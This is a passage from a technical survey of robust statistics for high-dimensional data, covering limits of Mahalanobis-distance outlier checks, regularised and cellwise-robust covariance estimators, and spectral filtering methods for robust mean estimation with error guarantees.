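P projects any list of n numbers onto the space that the columns of Y span. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so every column of Y is perpendicular to the vector whose n entries are all 1. The matrix that projects onto that vector has 1/n in every cell, and adding it to P gives another projection matrix, H. A projection never lengthens a vector, so no diagonal entry of H exceeds 1. It follows that Pᵢᵢ ≤ 1 − 1/n, and

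D²ᵢ ≤ (n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

Once d reaches n − 1, the columns of Y and the vector of ones together span all n dimensions, provided that the points contain no redundancies such as exact duplicates. H is then the identity matrix, so its diagonal entries all equal 1 and every point lies exactly at the ceiling. With more variables than that, the covariance matrix has no inverse, but a generalized inverse, which uses only the directions in which the data vary, gives the same result.

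The ceiling explains two earlier examples. With one variable and five points, no point can lie more than 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, which is why the check missed the mistyped length of 63.1. For the nine people measured by height and weight, the ceiling on the squared distance is 64/9 ≈ 7.1, below the cutoff of 7.38, so a test that used all nine records to estimate the covariance could not have flagged anyone, whatever their values.

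Larger samples have the same problem in high dimensions. With 100 points and 80 variables, the 95% cutoff is 101.9, but no point's squared distance can exceed 98.0, so the check cannot flag any outlier.

Pires and Branco also show that once d reaches n − 1, all pairs of points are equally far apart after whitening. Every dataset of n points then has the same shape, an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four, so Mahalanobis distances contain no information about outliers. Searching for a projection that reveals outliers doesn't help, because every point has a direction in which it stands apart while all the others coincide.

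Pires and Branco tested five outlier detection methods whose developers recommended them for high-dimensional data. They simulated 500 clean datasets modelled on a study of colon tissue, with 2,000 gene measurements on 40 tumor samples and 22 normal ones. Each method should have flagged 2.5% of clean points, or about one of the 40 simulated tumor samples. ROBPCA, a robust form of principal component analysis, flagged a median of 12, and another method flagged 17. With only five of the 2,000 genes, both came much closer to the intended rate. The two methods that did reasonably well with all 2,000 genes begin by reducing the data to a few principal components. On the real tissue samples, all five methods reported outliers but agreed on only two.

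### Mahalanobis distance on network representations

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a neural network computes for an input. Around 2020, Mahalanobis distance in representation space became a popular way to recognize inputs unlike anything in the training data. In this task the training data are clean and the suspicious points are new, unlike in the search for poisoned examples, but both tasks depend on the same covariance estimate.

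*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) examines that estimate at realistic sizes. The image classifier ResNet-101 produces 2,048 numbers per image, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 5,000 training images per class. The paper simulates clean Gaussian data with 2,000 variables. Outliers became recognizable only beyond a distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, and about 50 with 20,000.

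These figures follow from the F-distribution. Under it, a typical new clean point lies at a distance of 57.8 with 5,000 training points and 47.1 with 20,000, compared with 44.7 when the covariance is known. In both simulations the limit is about three and a half standard deviations above the typical distance. With 5,000 training points, a shift of 8 raises the typical distance only from 57.8 to 58.7. A shift of 32 raises it to 71, which is consistent with Maciejewski and colleagues' finding that shifts of 32 were easy to separate. They also tried the MCD, which widened the gap between training points and new ones even when there were more than five points per variable, the usual rule of thumb.

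Their results on real images were less clear-cut. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen inlier, so random guessing scores 50%. For ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class scored 100% on random noise, 89% on photographs of house numbers and 86% on photographs of other kinds of objects. Plain Euclidean distance, which needs no covariance estimate, scored 99%, 93% and 87%. For a different network trained on 100 classes, Euclidean distance scored 75% on the house numbers, against 81% for Mahalanobis distance. They concluded that no version of the distance was best everywhere.

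Comparisons like these mix the effect of the covariance estimate with the effect of the representations. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) separated the two by keeping the 768-dimensional representations fixed and changing only the covariance estimate. They trained a language model to sort users' requests by purpose, using five examples per category, and used Mahalanobis distance to recognize requests that fit no category. The AUROC was 85% when they estimated the covariance from 60 points and 98.9% when they used about 30,000. Most of the gain came from the first 400 points. Since the representations didn't change, they already contained the information needed to separate the two groups.

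Having too little data per dimension still limits more recent methods. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, gave each class its own covariance matrix but let the classes share information about it. On the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with 768-dimensional representations, this model scored 70.7% on outliers that resembled the training images, while a method with one covariance shared by all classes scored 80.0%. The classes did differ in covariance, so the more flexible model was closer to the truth, but some classes had fewer images than dimensions. On CIFAR-10, with 512 dimensions and about ten images per dimension in each class, the flexible model scored slightly higher than the shared one, 90.6% against 89.8%.

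### When more variables help

All the calculations with a fixed shift assume that new variables add only noise. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, blame irrelevant variables, rather than the number of variables itself, for hiding outliers. They argue that if an outlier deviates in every variable, more variables make it easier to find.

Power can rise with dimension when every variable contributes to the outlier's shift. Suppose an outlier's center lies half a standard deviation from the mean in every whitened variable. Then s² is d/4, which grows faster than the noise of √(2d). With a known covariance and a 5% false-positive rate, the power is 14% at 10 variables and above 99.9% at 1,000. More generally, when d is large, an additional variable increases power if its squared shift is more than half the average squared shift of the existing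 variables.

A variable can also help detect an outlier whose value on it is ordinary. Someone 182 cm tall has a D² of only 1.44 on height alone, using the clean figures for persons A to H. If that person weighs the average 70 kg, adding weight raises D² to 4.0, because tall people in the clean data tend to be heavier. Maciejewski and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations. A shift of 8 became much easier to detect once half of the 2,000 variables were correlated with one another in the clean data and none were in the outliers.

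Zimek and colleagues note that different outliers may deviate in different variables, which makes it difficult to choose only the relevant ones in advance. But using all the variables can reduce power when the analyst must also estimate the covariance. Suppose the estimate uses 1,000 clean points, and new outliers again shift by half a standard deviation in every variable. With the correct F cutoff, power is about 45% with 100 variables and 80% with 500, but only about 40% with 900. Adding variables stops helping once their number reaches half the number of points, even when every variable carries the same amount of signal.

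## Can the classical estimators be repaired for many variables?

A better covariance estimate can recover some of the lost power, but no estimator can remove the noise that extra variables add to a distance. The MCD needs repair most urgently, because it stops working altogether when there are enough variables.

In one dataset, chemists measured the near-infrared absorption of 39 gasoline samples at 226 wavelengths. Any 30 of these samples span at most 29 dimensions around their mean, so they have no variance in at least 197 directions. The covariance matrix of every subset of 30 therefore has a determinant of zero, and the MCD cannot be used to choose between the subsets.

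First reducing the data to a few robust principal components doesn't solve this. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw point out that a covariance matrix rebuilt from q components has d − q eigenvalues equal to zero, so it lacks the inverse that Mahalanobis distances require.

### The regularised MCD

The minimum regularized covariance determinant (MRCD) estimator of Boudt and colleagues mixes each subset's covariance with a fixed matrix that does have an inverse. It first centers each column at its median and divides it by a robust measure of spread. For a subset with covariance S, it then computes

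K = ρT + (1 − ρ)cS,

where T is the target matrix, ρ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, and c is the MCD's consistency factor. The MRCD selects the subset for which K has the smallest determinant. The usual target is the identity matrix, which treats the columns as uncorrelated. An alternative target gives every pair of columns the same correlation, estimated robustly from the data.

With the identity as target, an eigenvalue λ of cS becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)λ, so an eigenvalue of zero becomes ρ. The weight ρ is the smallest that keeps the largest eigenvalue of K at no more than 50 times the smallest. If the eigenvalues of cS range from 0 to 10, ρ must be 10/59, about 0.17. If the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of cS is already below 50, ρ is zero and the MRCD coincides with the MCD on the standardized data. Boudt and colleagues recommend the limit of 50 and use it in their simulations,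 although one step in their description of the algorithm gives 1,000.

The search starts from six robust estimates instead of random subsets and improves each one with C-steps. C-steps still never raise the determinant, because the target contributes the same amount before and after each step. Each starting subset yields its own ρ, but comparing the subsets requires a single value. The algorithm uses the largest ρ if it is at most 0.1, and otherwise the greater of 0.1 and the median. This prevents one contaminated start from imposing a large ρ on the others.

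On the gasoline data, Boudt and colleagues computed the MRCD for a range of subset sizes and saw an abrupt change at 34. They therefore used a subset of 33 samples, which gave ρ = 0.11, and the resulting distances revealed all six samples with added ethanol.

They also simulated 500 datasets for each of several sizes. The table shows the average squared error per entry of the covariance matrix for 200 points and 400 variables, where every true variance is 1. The last row shows the error for a regularised sample covariance, which has no protection against outliers.

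| Estimator | Clean data | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCD, h = half the data | 0.0083 | 0.0097 | 0.0106 |
| MRCD, h = 75% of the data | 0.0053 | 0.0062 | 0.578 |
| MRCD, h = all the data | 0.0039 | 0.164 | 0.958 |
| Regularised sample covariance | 0.0007 | 2.98 | 14.7 |

Like the MCD, the MRCD stays accurate as long as its subset is small enough to leave out all the outliers. These outliers were easy to find, though, because they lay 50 units from the center, while clean points with 400 variables typically lie about 20 units away. The table also omits errors in the inverse matrix, which Mahalanobis distance uses. With 20% outliers, the error in the inverse was 0.061 for the MRCD at h = 75% and 0.064 for the unprotected estimate, so the MRCD was barely more accurate. The difference was much larger with 800 points and 100 variables, where the errors were 0.15 and 0.41.

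### What regularisation costs

Mixing in the target makes outliers harder to detect in directions where the clean data vary little. Person I, at 182 cm and 58 kg, lies in such a direction. After standardization, the clean covariance of height and weight has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and person I's D² is 2.88/0.2 = 14.4. Two variables don't need regularization, but they show its effect. With ρ = 0.1, the smaller eigenvalue rises to 0.28 and D² falls to 10.3. With ρ = 0.25, D² is 7.2, just below the cutoff of 7.38. At ρ = 1, person I and someone of 182 cm and 82 kg would both have a D² of 2.88, because the matrix would no longer include the correlation between height and weight.

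The MRCD is also not affine equivariant. Changing units doesn't affect its results, because it standardizes each column, but combining columns does. If the analyst replaces height and weight with their sum and difference, the clean columns are uncorrelated, so their correlation matrix matches the identity target. Person I's D² is then 14.4 for any ρ. With ρ = 0.25, whether this record passes the test depends on which pair of columns the analyst uses.

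In return, the smallest eigenvalue of K can't fall below ρ, however many points an adversary controls. The guarantee against other failures is weaker. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) notes that nobody can formally prove a breakdown point for the fast algorithms that approximate the MCD and MRCD, although simulations support their accuracy.

### When single entries are wrong

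All the methods so far treat a record as either good or bad. But if a clerk typed person I's weight as 58 instead of 85, the height is still correct. Statisticians call such errors in individual entries cellwise contamination, after the cells of the data table. It arises when each column comes from a separate sensor that can fail on its own, or when several companies report figures to one database.

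If each cell is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the expected share of rows with at least one wrong cell is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵈ.

With 1% of cells wrong and 100 columns, the share of rows with at least one wrong cell is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A method that looks for a clean half of the rows then can't succeed, because only 37% are clean. The share of affected rows passes one half at 69 columns. With 1,000 columns, only about one row in 23,000 would be clean, and even a cell error rate of 0.07% would affect half the rows.

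Throwing out every affected row would waste mostly good data, so the aim is to find the wrong cells. This is harder than filling in missing values because nothing marks the wrong cells, and they may not be unusual for their column, as person I's record shows. With only two columns, it isn't clear which value is wrong. Another column, such as waist measurement or clothing size, could show which one is.

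Cellwise errors also make affine equivariance less desirable. When an analyst takes linear combinations of the columns, one wrong cell affects every combination that includes its column. A method for finding wrong cells therefore has to work with the columns as recorded.

### Transforming each column

The fastest repair limits the influence of extreme cells before computing any covariance. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2019), in *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data*, call their version wrapping. For each column they estimate a robust center and spread, and express every value as a number z of robust standard deviations from the center. They then change z as follows:

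- If z is at most 1.5 in either direction, it stays as it is.
- Between 1.5 and 4, it moves back toward zero along a smooth curve, so that 2 becomes about 1.45 and 3 becomes about 1.07.
- Beyond 4, it becomes zero.

The robust estimate is the ordinary covariance of the transformed columns. In Gaussian data, the transformation leaves about 87% of values unchanged. For uncorrelated variables, the resulting correlation has 89% efficiency. Its breakdown point, here the share of bad points that can pull a perfect correlation down to zero, is 25%.

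Since wrapping handles each column separately, it adds almost nothing to the cost of an ordinary correlation matrix. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw timed several methods on a laptop with 1,000 points. The times are in seconds:

| Variables | MCD | OGK | Wrapping | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8 | 2.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 1,599 | 44.8 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | cannot run | 167 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
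| 5,000 | cannot run | 4,389 | 17.4 | 16.8 |
| 20,000 | cannot run | too slow | 275 | 274 |

They also used wrapping to speed up a method that predicts each cell from the columns most correlated with its own column and flags cells far from their predicted values. On 12,600 gene measurements for 136 prostate patients, the method took less than a minute and flagged 33 rows as outlying. All 33 came from a test set of 34 patients that a different laboratory had measured.

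Their largest example is a video of a car park, with 230 frames and 921,600 color values per frame. Two men walk through the scene, contaminating a minority of the pixels in every frame. Principal components computed from the wrapped data described the background, and the pixels that departed from it showed the men. The analysis took about two minutes and never formed the full covariance matrix, which would have had nearly a trillion entries.

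But wrapping cannot correct an outlying row whose individual values are all ordinary. Person I is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean height and 1.2 below the mean weight, so wrapping leaves both values unchanged. Twenty copies of that record would distort the covariance much as they did before. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw therefore still recommend the MCD for up to about 20 variables, because it can resist outlying rows even when each value is ordinary. Wrapping also doesn't solve the problem of having more columns than rows, because the covariance of the wrapped data still has no inverse.

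### Combining both kinds of protection in cellRCov

By the early 2020s, an analyst with many variables could guard against bad rows with the MRCD, or against bad cells with wrapping or rank correlations. Estimators that handled both were practical only up to about 20 variables. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Covariance in High Dimensions* (Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw, 2025, revised May 2026) proposes cellRCov to remove that limit.

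The method splits the data into a part that follows a few main patterns and a remainder. For persons A to H, the main pattern is the line from "shorter and lighter" to "taller and heavier". Each person's fitted point is the nearest point on that line, and the residual is the actual point minus the fitted point. Person I's fitted point is the group mean, and the residual is +12 cm and −12 kg.

1. cellRCov divides each column by a robust measure of its spread.
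2. It fits a subspace with a small number of dimensions, k. Ordinary principal component analysis minimizes the sum of all squared residuals, so one wild cell can tilt the fit. cellRCov caps the contribution of each cell and then caps the total for each row.
3. It estimates the covariance of the fitted points. Each row now has only k coordinates, few enough for the MCD, which guards against rows that fit the subspace well but lie far out along it.
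4. It computes the covariance of the residuals, giving less weight to cells with large residuals and to rows that fit badly overall.
5. It stabilizes the residual covariance R by replacing it with (1 − δ)R + δ·diag(R), where diag(R) keeps the variances and sets all covariances to zero. This is the ridge step. It leaves the variances alone and shrinks every covariance by the fraction δ.
6. It adds the two covariance matrices and restores the original units.

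cellRCov chooses both settings from the data. It sets k to the number of components that improve the fit more than they would in 99% of random datasets without structure. For δ, it repeatedly splits the data and picks the value for which the shrunken estimate from one part best matches the unshrunken estimate from the other. Computing time grows roughly as n·d², as it does for the ordinary covariance matrix.

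Centofanti and colleagues tested the method on 100 Gaussian points with 30, 60 or 120 variables, using 200 datasets per setting. In one scenario they replaced a random 20% of the cells with a fixed value, which they varied from 0 to 10. Even with 30 variables, only about one row in 800 would have no replaced cells. In another scenario they moved 20% of the rows in the direction where clean data vary least. A third combined 10% bad cells with 10% bad rows.

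The regularised sample covariance failed in all three scenarios. The MRCD failed with bad cells, and an estimator based on rank correlations did poorly with bad rows. A cellwise version of the MCD handled bad cells but deteriorated when 20% of the rows were bad. Only cellRCov did well throughout, including when a further 20% of the cells were missing. Some of the error curves peaked when the outliers were only two or three units out, because the method gives such values nearly full weight, so an attacker would do better to use these values than extreme ones.

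The paper's real-data test uses 115 welds, each with 750 measurements of electrical resistance. Molten metal had escaped from 70 of them, which weakens the joint. Mahalanobis distances from cellRCov separated bad welds from good ones with an AUROC of 98.1%. The regularised sample covariance reached 87.8%, the MRCD 77.4% and rank correlations 61.5%. More than half the rows were bad, so the MRCD was bound to perform poorly, while cellRCov could still use the normal parts of the affected curves. Most of the separation came from the residuals. This is a single small dataset, and its 750 variables are far fewer than the roughly 2,000 in a network's representation of an image.

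### What the repairs assume

When there are fewer points than variables, the data can't determine every entry of a covariance matrix, so each repair has to supply the missing information. The MRCD uses its target for this, and cellRCov uses a few main patterns plus a ridge step. Another regularised MCD, which Boudt and colleagues used for comparison, assumes that the inverse covariance is sparse, meaning most pairs of variables are unrelated once all the others are known.

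In *Robust covariance estimation with missing values and cell-wise contamination*, Lounici and Pacreau (2023) show how much a low-rank structure helps. They remove suspicious cells, treat them as missing, and correct the covariance for the gaps. If a share q of the cells remains, filling the gaps with zeros in centered data multiplies the estimated variances by q and the covariances by q². Dividing by these factors removes the bias without inverting any matrix.

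Their error bounds depend on the effective rank r, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For 1,000 uncorrelated variables with equal variance, r is 1,000. If one direction accounts for half the total variance, r is 2. When there are at least as many variables as points, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of √(r/n)/q, relative to the largest eigenvalue. Raising r from 5 to 250 makes this unavoidable error about seven times as large.

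Low rank can also cause problems because it produces eigenvalues near zero. Lounici and Pacreau found that two earlier cellwise methods, both of which invert the covariance matrix, failed on a dataset with only 13 variables.

Their own approach depends on the filter that removes the bad cells. When they replaced cells with a single extreme value, a simple threshold removed every bad cell at a contamination rate of 10% but none at 20%. A filter that also used correlations between columns removed nearly all bad cells at 20%, but at 30% it left bad cells in about 3.5% of the table. Once filtering failed, the estimate was no better than the ordinary covariance.

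The theory behind these bounds assumes that cells are corrupted at random, independently of one another and of the true values. That is reasonable for failing sensors, but an attacker can coordinate the changes. In the attack that places 5% of the points one standard deviation above the mean in each of 1,000 variables, each planted value is within the normal range for its variable, so wrapping leaves all the planted points unchanged.

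Centofanti and colleagues prove that the cellRCov estimate converges as clean data accumulate, and that a vanishingly small share of contamination has a limited effect on it. Neither result bounds the damage from an adversary who controls, say, 5% of the data. Bounding that damage requires estimators with worst-case guarantees.

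## How does a spectral filter find outliers that distances miss?

Estimators with worst-case guarantees rely on one fact about variance. Suppose outliers make up a share ε of the data and move the sample mean by δ in some direction. The other points dilute their effect, so the outliers must lie δ/ε from the true mean on average in that direction. Variance averages squared distances, so they add at least

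ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. An adversary can move the mean only by pushing many points the same way, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers, and this stretches the data in that direction.

Take whitened data with ε = 5%, where the outliers scatter like clean points around a center 5 standard deviations from the mean. They move the sample mean by 0.25, and δ²/ε is 1.25. Measured around the sample's own mean, the variance in that direction is

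1 + ε(1 − ε)·5² ≈ 2.19,

compared with 1 in clean data. The dimension does not appear in this formula, so the variance is 2.19 with two variables and with 10,000. The distance check, by contrast, caught 99.7% of such outliers with two variables but only 14% with 1,000.

The top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix approximates the direction of the shift, so the analyst doesn't need to know it in advance. With 1,000 variables and 100,000 points, sampling noise alone pushes eigenvalues no higher than about 1.21, so an eigenvalue of 2.19 stands out. The top eigenvector lies within about 7 degrees of the true direction.

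Each point's position along this direction is a single number, free of the noise from the other variables. Removing every point more than 3 standard deviations from the sample mean along the direction eliminates about 4,800 of the 5,000 outliers and 340 of the 95,000 clean points. This reduces the error of the mean in that direction from 0.25 to about 0.01. The distance check at its 5% cutoff would flag about 700 outliers and 4,750 clean points.

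The same step finds the planted points when an attacker places all of them at distance √d from the true mean. With d = 1,000 variables, those points sit about 30 standard deviations from the sample mean along the top eigenvector.

### Stability

An adversary in the strong contamination model can also delete clean points, so a guarantee must hold for whatever clean points remain. The condition that ensures this is stability. A clean dataset is stable with radius r if the following holds in every direction, for every subset that keeps at least a share 1 − ε of the points:

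- the subset's mean is within r of the true mean;
- the subset's average squared deviation from the true mean is within r²/ε of 1.

For a very large Gaussian sample with variance 1 in every direction and ε = 5%, deleting the 5% of points farthest along one direction moves the mean by 0.109. Deleting the 5% farthest from the mean on either side lowers the variance in that direction from 1 to 0.76. A stability radius of 0.11 allows both changes, since it lets the mean move by 0.11 and the variance change by 0.11²/0.05 = 0.24. With high probability, a large enough Gaussian sample is stable in all directions at once.

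### A certificate for the mean

Stability leads to a result that Diakonikolas and Kane describe as central to all known methods of this kind. Suppose an adversary has corrupted a share ε of a stable dataset. If the top eigenvalue of the corrupted data's covariance matrix is at most 1 + λ, then the sample mean is within a constant multiple of

r + √(ελ)

of the true mean. The top eigenvalue thus certifies the mean without identifying a single outlier. The proof is short:

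1. Split the data into the surviving clean points, with mean a, and the planted points, with mean b. Let g = b − a be the gap between the two means.
2. The covariance of the whole dataset is the weighted average of the two groups' covariances plus ε(1 − ε)ggᵀ, which comes from the gap.
3. Look at the variance in the direction of g. The planted points' own variance can't be negative. By stability, the clean points' variance is at least about 1 − r²/ε. The gap contributes ε(1 − ε)|g|².
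4. The total is at most 1 + λ. Solving for the gap shows that |g| is at most of order r/ε + √(λ/ε).
5. The sample mean equals a + εg. Since a is within r of the true mean, the error is at most r + ε|g|, which is of order r + √(ελ).

With ε = 5%, r = 0.11 and a top eigenvalue of 1.2, these steps put the sample mean within about 0.27 of the true mean in any dimension. Without a limit on the eigenvalue, the √d attack moves the sample mean by 1.58 when there are 1,000 variables.

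A large eigenvalue doesn't prove that the mean is wrong. For example, two equal groups of outliers at +5 and −5 would raise the variance to about 2.2 without moving the mean.

### The filter

When the certificate fails, the analyst has a direction in which outliers have an unusually large effect. The spectral filter uses it to clean the data:

1. Compute the mean m and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
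2. Find the top eigenvector v and its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is close enough to 1, return m.
3. Otherwise, give each point x the score (v·(x − m))², its squared deviation along v.
4. Remove points with high scores and go back to step 1.

The filter can't avoid removing some clean points, so step 4 needs a rule that removes more outliers than clean points. For Gaussian data, the analyst knows how quickly the tails should thin out, and can use this to set a conservative upper bound on the share of clean points beyond any given distance. The filter finds a distance where the actual share is more than four times this bound and removes every point beyond it. Fewer than a third of the removed points are then clean. Such a distance must exist, because otherwise the outliers would include too few extreme values to account for the excess variance.

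If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is bounded, the filter has no known tail to compare the data with, so it removes points at random instead. It keeps the scores of the highest-scoring fraction ε of the points and sets the rest to zero. It then removes each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score.

This works because outliers account for most of the remaining score. In the example with a shift of 5, outliers make up 5% of the points but contribute 54% of the total score. Among the top-scoring 5% of points, they contribute about 98% of the score. More generally, stability limits how much of the variance any small group of clean points can contribute, so when the top eigenvalue is too large, at least half of the remaining score comes from outliers. In expectation, the filter then removes at least as many outliers as clean points.

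A round can still remove too many clean points by chance. To bound that risk, Diakonikolas and Kane add the number of missing clean points to the number of remaining outliers. This total starts at no more than 2εn, its expected value never rises, and it can't be negative, so it has at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching three times its starting value. If it stays below that level, the data remain close enough to the clean sample for the certificate to apply when the filter stops.

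The analyst can remove points by deciding on each one independently, or by drawing one random threshold and dropping every point that scores above it. A deterministic alternative reduces the points' weights in proportion to their scores, but it may take as many as εn rounds. In experiments on real data with planted outliers, a random threshold usually needed only a few rounds.

Klivans, Long and Servedio removed outliers along the top eigenvector in 2009, before these guarantees were proved, to train linear classifiers on corrupted data. Their method removed only points that had to be outliers. Its error grows with the logarithm of the dimension, which Diakonikolas and Kane attribute to this restriction.

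### Choosing weights by convex programming

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* introduced the filter in 2016, along with a second method that weights points instead of deleting them. No point may receive a weight above 1/((1 − ε)n), so the weights can discard at most a share ε of the data. The method searches for weights that give a covariance with no large eigenvalue. Such weights exist, since equal weights on the surviving clean points would do, and a version of the certificate guarantees that any such weights give an accurate mean.

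Changing the weights also moves the mean used to compute the variance, so the variance is not linear in the weights and the search is not a standard convex problem. When a weighting has too much variance in some direction, the method holds that weighting's mean fixed. The average squared deviation from this fixed mean in that direction is linear in the weights. It is 1 + λ for the current weighting and lower for the ideal one, so it defines a plane that separates the two. The ellipsoid algorithm, a general method for convex problems, uses such planes to shrink the region that contains the ideal weighting.

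The convex method takes polynomial time but is slow in practice, whereas the filter needs only approximate eigenvectors. In 2016 the convex method needed less data than the filter and assumed only stability, while the filter also assumed that the distribution's tails were known. The randomised filter removes that assumption.

Lai, Rao and Vempala found a different solution in the same year. They first remove extreme points, which keeps the average eigenvalue close to 1, so the smaller half of the eigenvalues can't be large. They use the sample mean in the directions corresponding to that half, then project the data onto the remaining directions and repeat. For Gaussian data, their error is larger than the filter's by a factor of order √(log d).

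### Why simple reweighting works

Methods that adjust weights a little at a time, using one top eigenvector per step, are much simpler than the ellipsoid algorithm. But the problem they solve is not convex, so in principle they could get stuck at a poor weighting. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, November 2026) explains in detail when this doesn't happen.

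They compare the observable problem with a hidden one. The hidden objective measures deviations from the true mean, subtracts the true covariance and takes the largest eigenvalue of the result. It is convex because its reference point doesn't move with the weights, but nobody can compute it without knowing the answer. Let t be the distance between the current weighted mean and the mean under the best weights for the hidden problem, and let ε be the share of weight that the method may discard. The proof combines two facts that hold once t is well above the unavoidable statistical error:

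- The hidden objective exceeds its minimum by at least about ((1 − ε)/ε)·t². This is the δ²/ε argument again, with t as the shift.
- A downhill step computed from the observable data misjudges the hidden objective by at most about 2t².

The step makes progress when (1 − ε)/ε is greater than 2, that is, when ε is less than one third. At ε = 5%, the comparison is 19t² against 2t², a wide margin. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had already found this threshold and showed that, at or above it, a method can stop at a weighting arbitrarily far from the best one. Oliveira and colleagues also observed the threshold in simulations of all four algorithms they studied.

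One of the four measures the distance between two weightings by the distance between their means. It converges in fewer steps than the others, but each step takes more computation. Very distant outliers slow all four down, so in the worst case the analyst should remove them first.

### Error rates and lower bounds

The achievable accuracy of the estimated mean depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. The table omits constant factors and assumes a large sample. "Known covariance" means the analyst can whiten the data correctly.

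| Clean data | Error of the efficient methods | Unavoidable error | Efficient methods at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε | 0.09 |
| Tails no heavier than Gaussian, known covariance | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √ε | √ε | 0.22 |

None of these errors depends on the dimension. The √ε in the last row arises because an adversary can delete clean points. Suppose 95% of the clean values are 0 and the other 5% are 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.47. The variance is 0.95, within the limit, and the mean is 0.22. If an adversary replaces the 5% with zeros, the dataset is identical to clean data with mean 0. No method can tell the two cases apart, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of them.

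The efficient methods fall short of the best possible rate only in the Gaussian row. The Tukey median reaches ε, but computing it is intractable in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a more elaborate filter also reaches ε if the adversary can only add points. If the adversary can also delete points, evidence suggests that no fast algorithm does better than ε√log(1/ε). That evidence covers algorithms that use the data only through averages, which includes most known methods but not all possible ones.

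Earlier reweighting methods needed to know how heavy the tails were to reach the right rate. The four algorithms in Oliveira and colleagues' analysis reach it without that knowledge if the covariance is known or the variance is the same in all directions. They still need an upper limit on the number of outliers.

### Outliers that the filter leaves behind

The filter stops when the top eigenvalue is small enough, whether or not outliers remain. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 points are outliers that share a shift of 2 standard deviations. They raise the variance in that direction to 1.19. A filter that stops when the top eigenvalue is at most 1.2 would return the mean immediately. That mean would be a good estimate, off by only 0.1 in that direction, but the filter would have missed all 5,000 outliers.

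Lowering the tolerance wouldn't solve this, because with 1,000 variables, sampling noise alone could exceed the lower tolerance at this sample size, and the filter would start removing clean points. An adversary can also scatter outliers in random directions at the typical distance of clean points. These outliers may be impossible to distinguish from clean points even in principle, but keeping them does little harm to the estimate because they largely cancel out.

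The points the filter removes are not a reliable list of outliers either. The randomised version guarantees only that, on average, at least half of them are outliers. In favorable cases the share is much higher, as with the 4,800 outliers and 340 clean points above.

The outliers that remain are harmless only to the mean, and may still distort a correlation or a trained model.

### Outliers in many directions

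An adversary can also slow the filter by splitting the outliers into groups that each shift in a different direction. The filter uses only the top eigenvector in each round, so it may have to find the groups one at a time, over as many as d rounds. Scoring the points just once along the top eigenvector would miss most of the groups, and scoring them by total distance would miss all of them because of the noise from other variables.

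Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, proposed a score between these extremes. For a dataset with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the score of a point x is

(x − m)ᵀU(x − m), where U = exp(αΣ) / trace(exp(αΣ)).

The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of Σ and replaces each eigenvalue λ of αΣ with e^λ. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the point's squared deviations along all the eigenvectors, and directions of high variance get more weight. At α = 0 every direction has equal weight, and the score is the squared distance from the mean divided by d. As α grows, the weight concentrates on the top eigenvector and the score approaches the ordinary filter's.

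This choice of U maximizes the entropy of the weights plus α times the weighted average variance. Entropy is higher when the weights are more evenly spread, so the formula balances high variance against covering many directions. The method is named after this entropy, which physicists use to describe quantum states.

Suppose there are 100 variables, and outliers have raised the variance in three directions to 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, while it remains 1 in the other 97. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues divide Σ by its largest eigenvalue and recommend α = 4. With these settings, each contaminated direction gets six to nine times as much weight as a clean one, so the filter raises the scores of outliers in all three directions at once.

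With a refined version of these scores, the number of filtering rounds grows only as a power of log d. Random projections keep each round fast by avoiding the need to store U. Up to logarithmic factors, the total running time is proportional to n·d, the size of the dataset. The fastest earlier methods took time of order n·d² or n·d/ε⁶, and at ε = 5% the factor 1/ε⁶ is 64 million. The new algorithm has the same error rates as the filter, √ε for bounded covariance and ε√log(1/ε) for Gaussian-like data. In 2026, Oliveira and colleagues still described it as the fastest method.

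Dong and colleagues tested the scores as an outlier detector on three kinds of data:

- simulated points with 128 variables and tight clusters of outliers in several directions;
- numerical representations of words from a Sherlock Holmes novel, with words from Wikipedia articles as outliers;
- about 4,500 small photographs, plus 500 in which they had set one pixel to a fixed value, using a different pixel and value for each group.

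In all three, the scores gave a higher AUROC than both total distance and the top eigenvector for a wide range of α. On the simulated data, the advantage over the top eigenvector grew with the number of directions. Methods based on distance to nearest neighbors did badly there, because the outliers were closer to their neighbors than any clean point was.

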